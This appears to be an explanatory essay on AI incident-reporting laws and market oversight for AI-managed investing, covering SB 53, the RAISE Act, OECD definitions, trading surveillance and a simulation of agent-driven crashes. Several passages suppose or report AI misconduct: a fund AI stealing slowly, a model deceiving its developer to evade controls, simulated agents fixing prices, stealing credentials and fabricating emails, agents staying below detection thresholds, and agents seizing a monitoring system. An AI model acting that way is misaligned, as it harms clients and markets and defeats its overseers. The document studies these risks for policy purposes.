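The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or a crime such as theft. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which includes harm from such a risk, as well as death or injury after someone gains unauthorized access to a model or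 the developer loses control of it.

The fund's AI wouldn't qualify if it only made honest mistakes. If it stole $50 million a year, and the owner had no close reference system, it might continue for about 27 years and take almost $1.4 billion. That exceeds the threshold, but it would qualify only if a court treated 27 years of small thefts as a single incident.

A market crash might not qualify either. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that a loss in the value of equity doesn't count as property damage. If a frontier model caused shares to lose $1 trillion in value, that loss alone apparently wouldn't reach the $1 billion threshold.

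Under one part of the definition, developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if no harm results. The deception must happen outside a test and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. This could expose some malicious systems early, but it wouldn't cover an AI that lied only to the fund's owner and not to its developer.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in 2025 set a financial threshold of $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property", which describes a fund's losses better than California's wording does. But the harm also had to involve a weapon of mass destruction or conduct that would be a crime if a person did it, so most honest errors wouldn't have counted, however large the losses. Governor Hochul signed the act after agreeing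 on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

### Incidents and hazards

The OECD's definition is much broader. As the European Commission summarizes it, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, and a hazard is one in which it could. The harm can be to property or communities and doesn't have to be serious. A "series of events" also qualifies, so 20 years of slightly poor trades could be one incident. If an AI sold crash insurance too cheaply, the sales would be a hazard until the crash and an incident afterward.

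The OECD's definition doesn't oblige anyone to report. The table compares the definitions, using New York's original wording.

| Definition | Harm or danger required | Must it come from a single event? | Would someone have to report the fund's slow loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU serious incident | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of infrastructure, or a breach of rights | Not explicitly | Almost certainly not |
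| California critical safety incident | Death, injury, more than $1 billion in property loss, or deception of the developer | Yes, for the $1 billion threshold | No |
| New York safety incident (2025 wording) | 100 deaths or serious injuries, $1 billion in losses, or evidence of a higher risk of these | Not explicitly | No, unless the AI's conduct amounted to a crime |
| OECD incident | Any actual harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | No | It could count, but there is no duty to report |

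### Why lawmakers chose narrow definitions

The Commission wants to avoid a flood of reports that don't require any action. This is a serious problem when the incidents are financial losses. Suppose a law required a report whenever an AI-managed fund earned at least half a percentage point less in a year than its owner expected. With 5 points of noise in annual returns, 46% of sound funds would have to report each year. A regulator responsible for 10,000 sound funds would receive about 4,600 reports a year caused by bad luck alone.

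Politics also narrowed California's law. Governor Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2024, saying it lacked an empirical basis, according to an earlier analysis by the same committee. The later analysis describes how legislators then weakened the new bill to reduce opposition. They removed mandatory independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited several kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. The legislature also wanted to spare smaller companies and focus on the most capable models.

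A duty to report confirmed faults would produce far fewer reports than a duty to report poor results. An AXA Rosenberg employee found the missing conversion in June 2009, but the firm didn't tell the SEC until the end of March 2010. If the firm had obeyed a 15-day deadline, it would have disclosed the error about nine months earlier, but the deadline wouldn't have shortened the 26 months before anyone found the error.

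### What financial and competition authorities can already see

Financial regulators can monitor trading directly, without waiting for incident reports. After the Flash Crash of 2010, the SEC ordered the stock exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that tracks orders for US shares and options from start to finish. Brokers must report their orders to it. Surveillance software can search such records for manipulation, including orders that a trader places to mislead others and then cancels. This software could catch a malicious AI that manipulates prices, but it isn't designed to flag one that legally chooses slightly worse shares.

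EU investment firms go further and identify the algorithm behind each trade they report. But each firm assigns its own codes. If 30 firms use the same AI model, a regulator sees 30 different codes and can't tell from the reports that the firms share a model. Regulators also depend on the accuracy of the data they receive, as Citadel Securities' five years of wrong labels showed.

Other rules require banks to check their models. US bank regulators told banks in 2011 to have independent staff test each model and compare its predictions with results. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has expected similar checks from large banks since 2024. Such a test might well have found AXA Rosenberg's error. But testing one bank's model doesn't show how it would interact with other banks' models.

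In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board proposed indicators for monitoring AI across the financial system, including measures of dependence on outside suppliers. It found that most authorities were still at an early stage and struggled to get comparable data.

Competition authorities can detect some harm that no single seller would report. Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report their price changes to a unit of the national competition authority. Researchers used those prices, which no driver or station could have collected alone, to find that pricing software had raised margins.

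On March 31, 2026, the UK's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators published a joint paper, *The Future of Agentic AI*. A single retail agent could concern all four regulators. According to Mondaq's legal commentary, the paper describes simulations in which agents fixed prices, stole credentials and fabricated emails. The regulators want agents to produce auditable records, and they warn companies not to ignore the risk of collusion when agents set prices.

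The paper's next steps are mostly further research and discussion, and it doesn't set policy. Mondaq's commentary points out that the regulators call existing rules adequate but describe harms those rules weren't designed for. It also reports that many large companies have stopped waiting and now ban their suppliers from using AI agents at all. Such a ban blocks even an agent that only schedules a supplier's own deliveries.

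### Identifiers and shared records

Researchers have proposed collecting much more information about what agents do. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving every agent in a market, including those created by other agents, an unforgeable identifier linked to its owner's verified legal identity. A tamper-proof ledger would record transactions and the main reasons for each decision.

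Suppose 400 agents each spend $50,000 a month with the same overpriced supplier. The purchases look like 400 independent choices if the records identify only the agents, but if investigators can trace the identifiers in the records to legal owners, they can see that one company runs all the agents and owns the supplier.

Because advanced agents would probably stay just below any fixed threshold, Tomašev and colleagues want overseers to use hidden measures that change over time, as financial auditors do. Overseers might examine how many trades an agent makes one month and who it trades with the next. They would also search for groups of supposedly independent agents that trade in circles or fix prices. Before an important task, an agent would deposit money that it would lose if an independent overseer found it malicious or negligent.

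The Google DeepMind researchers were mainly concerned that many limited agents could combine into a system with general intelligence. They reviewed possible safeguards but didn't test them. Their design also assumes that somebody controls the market. They would separate it from the real financial system and monitor everything that passes between the two. Robinhood's customers already use agents in the ordinary stock market, where no single organization has that much control.

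### A model of AI-managed wealth

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates what might happen if AI agents managed a large share of people's investments. The model covers 20 large US companies and builds its market from 8,312 days of real share returns between 1990 and 2022. Each client's agent forms a view of the shares, adjusts the portfolio, checks its risk and trades. In the main version, one AI supplier serves 80.5% of clients, matching its measured share of worldwide chatbot use.

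Half of the agents reduce a client's holdings when prices become more volatile. About 30% halve the holdings after the client has lost 15% from a peak. Clients also talk to their agents more after a large price move, which prompts more trading. These trades affect prices, so one agent's selling can trigger another's.

The main measure is how far the agents themselves push the market down over five days in the worst 1% of cases. This fall is at least 0.62% if they manage 1% of the market, and it rises to 1.41% if they manage 5% and 2.16% if they manage 15%. The AI agents caused a fall 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as a traditional automated adviser that had the same views but reviewed each client only once a month.

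Ordinary volatility barely rose, from 19.5% a year without agents to 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market, so a regulator who watched only volatility would have missed the danger.

Kohli also replayed real crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The danger was greatest in fast crashes. The 20 shares fell by about 40% in the 2020 crash, and the agents deepened that fall by 8.6 percentage points. But they made the low point in 2008 1.5 points shallower, because they sold early and began buying again before prices reached the bottom.

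Reliance on a few suppliers had less effect than the warnings about shared models might suggest. Agents with similar views mostly moved money from one share to another, which crowded individual shares but caused little selling of the whole market. The large falls came from automatic risk rules that made agents sell everything at the same time. Replacing the dominant supplier with ten equal ones made no measurable difference to those falls, but it reduced the damage when a single supplier failed. False information that reached only the dominant supplier's agents caused a fall of 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when it reached only the agents of one of ten equal suppliers.

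The worst falls were 63% smaller when agents spread their trades over five days, used different settings for their risk rules, and faced a limit on their combined trading during a rush. These changes had no measurable cost to clients. The reduction ranged from 59% to 70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions.

A regulator would need a warning before such a fall, so the study also proposes a fragility index:

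fragility = price impact × volatility × √(variation in agents' net trading) / (1 − feedback)

Feedback is the extra fall that the agents' selling causes after an initial fall. If every 1% fall leads to selling that pushes prices down another 0.2%, feedback is 0.2 and an initial 1% fall grows to 1 / (1 − 0.2), or 1.25%. In tests on 80 simulated economies, the index explained 56% of the variation in later falls, and it was just as accurate without the feedback term. The agents' share of the market explained 23%. The concentration of suppliers explained none, so counting suppliers, which is one of the easier things for a regulator to do, would not have helped predict these falls.

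The index did well partly because Kohli tested it in the same kind of simulated market that he designed it for. The agents are sets of rules rather than real language models, and the simulation has no traders who buy when the agents sell too much. The absolute figures are rough, since the main measure was 1.41% in one set of runs and 1.95% in another with what appear to be the same settings. Kohli, an independent researcher, has released the code, so others can check how much the results depend on his choices.

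### Measuring similar behaviour without seeing anyone's trades

The regulator doesn't need each client's trades to find out whether agents act alike. In Kohli's method, each platform divides a client's daily net trade by the usual size of that client's trades. A client who usually trades about $200 and sells $400 today scores −2. If S is the total of all clients' scores on a given day and N is the number of clients, then

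number of independent investors = N² / average of S²

Suppose there are 1,000 clients. If they trade independently, most of their scores cancel out and S² averages about 1,000, so they are equivalent to 1,000 independent investors. If they all make the same trades, S² averages a million, and they are equivalent to one investor. An average of 500,000 makes them equivalent to two. In Kohli's main scenario, the agents' views are about as varied as those of two independent investors, however many clients the agents have.

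The platforms can also hide their totals from the regulator and from each other. Suppose three platforms have totals of 30, −10 and 25. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, which one platform adds to its total and the other subtracts. The platforms might then report 85, −40 and 0. Each figure alone reveals nothing about that platform's total, but the three still add up to the true sum of 45 because the random numbers cancel.

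Someone might still learn about a client by comparing the overall total with and without that client's trades. To prevent this, the platforms add random noise to the total. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting Kohli tested, the noise changed the estimated number of independent investors by only about 0.2%.

The method detects similar trading, which isn't necessarily a fault. Agents might all sell a company's shares because it has just gone bankrupt. The method also wouldn't reveal a steady loss of half a percentage point a year, because it doesn't measure how well agents trade.

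### The costs of watching a whole market

A ledger of individual transactions threatens privacy more than combined totals do. If household agents recorded every purchase, the ledger could reveal an illness or a divorce. Totals avoid most of this problem, but an investigator can't use them to find a single cheating agent. A regulator could monitor totals routinely and require a court order to see individual records. That would protect most people's privacy and still allow investigations, though the court order would slow them down.

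False alarms become harmful if they stop people from trading. When Kohli tested a limit on agents' trading without the other two changes, the strictest version was active on 54% of days. When all three changes were combined, with a looser limit, it was active on only 0.7%. Noise added for privacy can also cause false alarms. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, it triggered the limit on an extra 23% of days, though with 10 million clients it made no difference. A regulator can also respond to an alarm by starting an investigation rather than halting trading, so that a false alarm does much less harm.

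Keeping secure records would cost small firms proportionally more. At $200,000 a year, the records would cost a $10 billion fund 0.002% of its assets, but a $10 million fund 2%. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want disclosure rules to take a firm's size into account. But if small firms were exempt, 1,000 of them with $10 million each would together manage as much as the $10 billion fund, possibly with the same AI. Requiring the AI's supplier to keep records for all of them would probably cost less than 1,000 separate systems.

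Firms find it harder to game measures that regulators keep secret, but it is unfair to hold a firm to a rule it doesn't know. Regulators can publish the rules on conduct and keep only their detection methods secret, much as tax authorities don't announce whom they will audit. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find out whether the monitoring works. An independent reviewer with access to the measures could plant faults and see whether the monitoring catches them.

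A central monitoring system would itself be a valuable target. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a group of AI agents, could take control of the system and disable it or turn it against others. A company that controlled it could hide its own agents' trades while watching everyone else's. Dividing control among several organizations would reduce that risk, but each would see less of the market.
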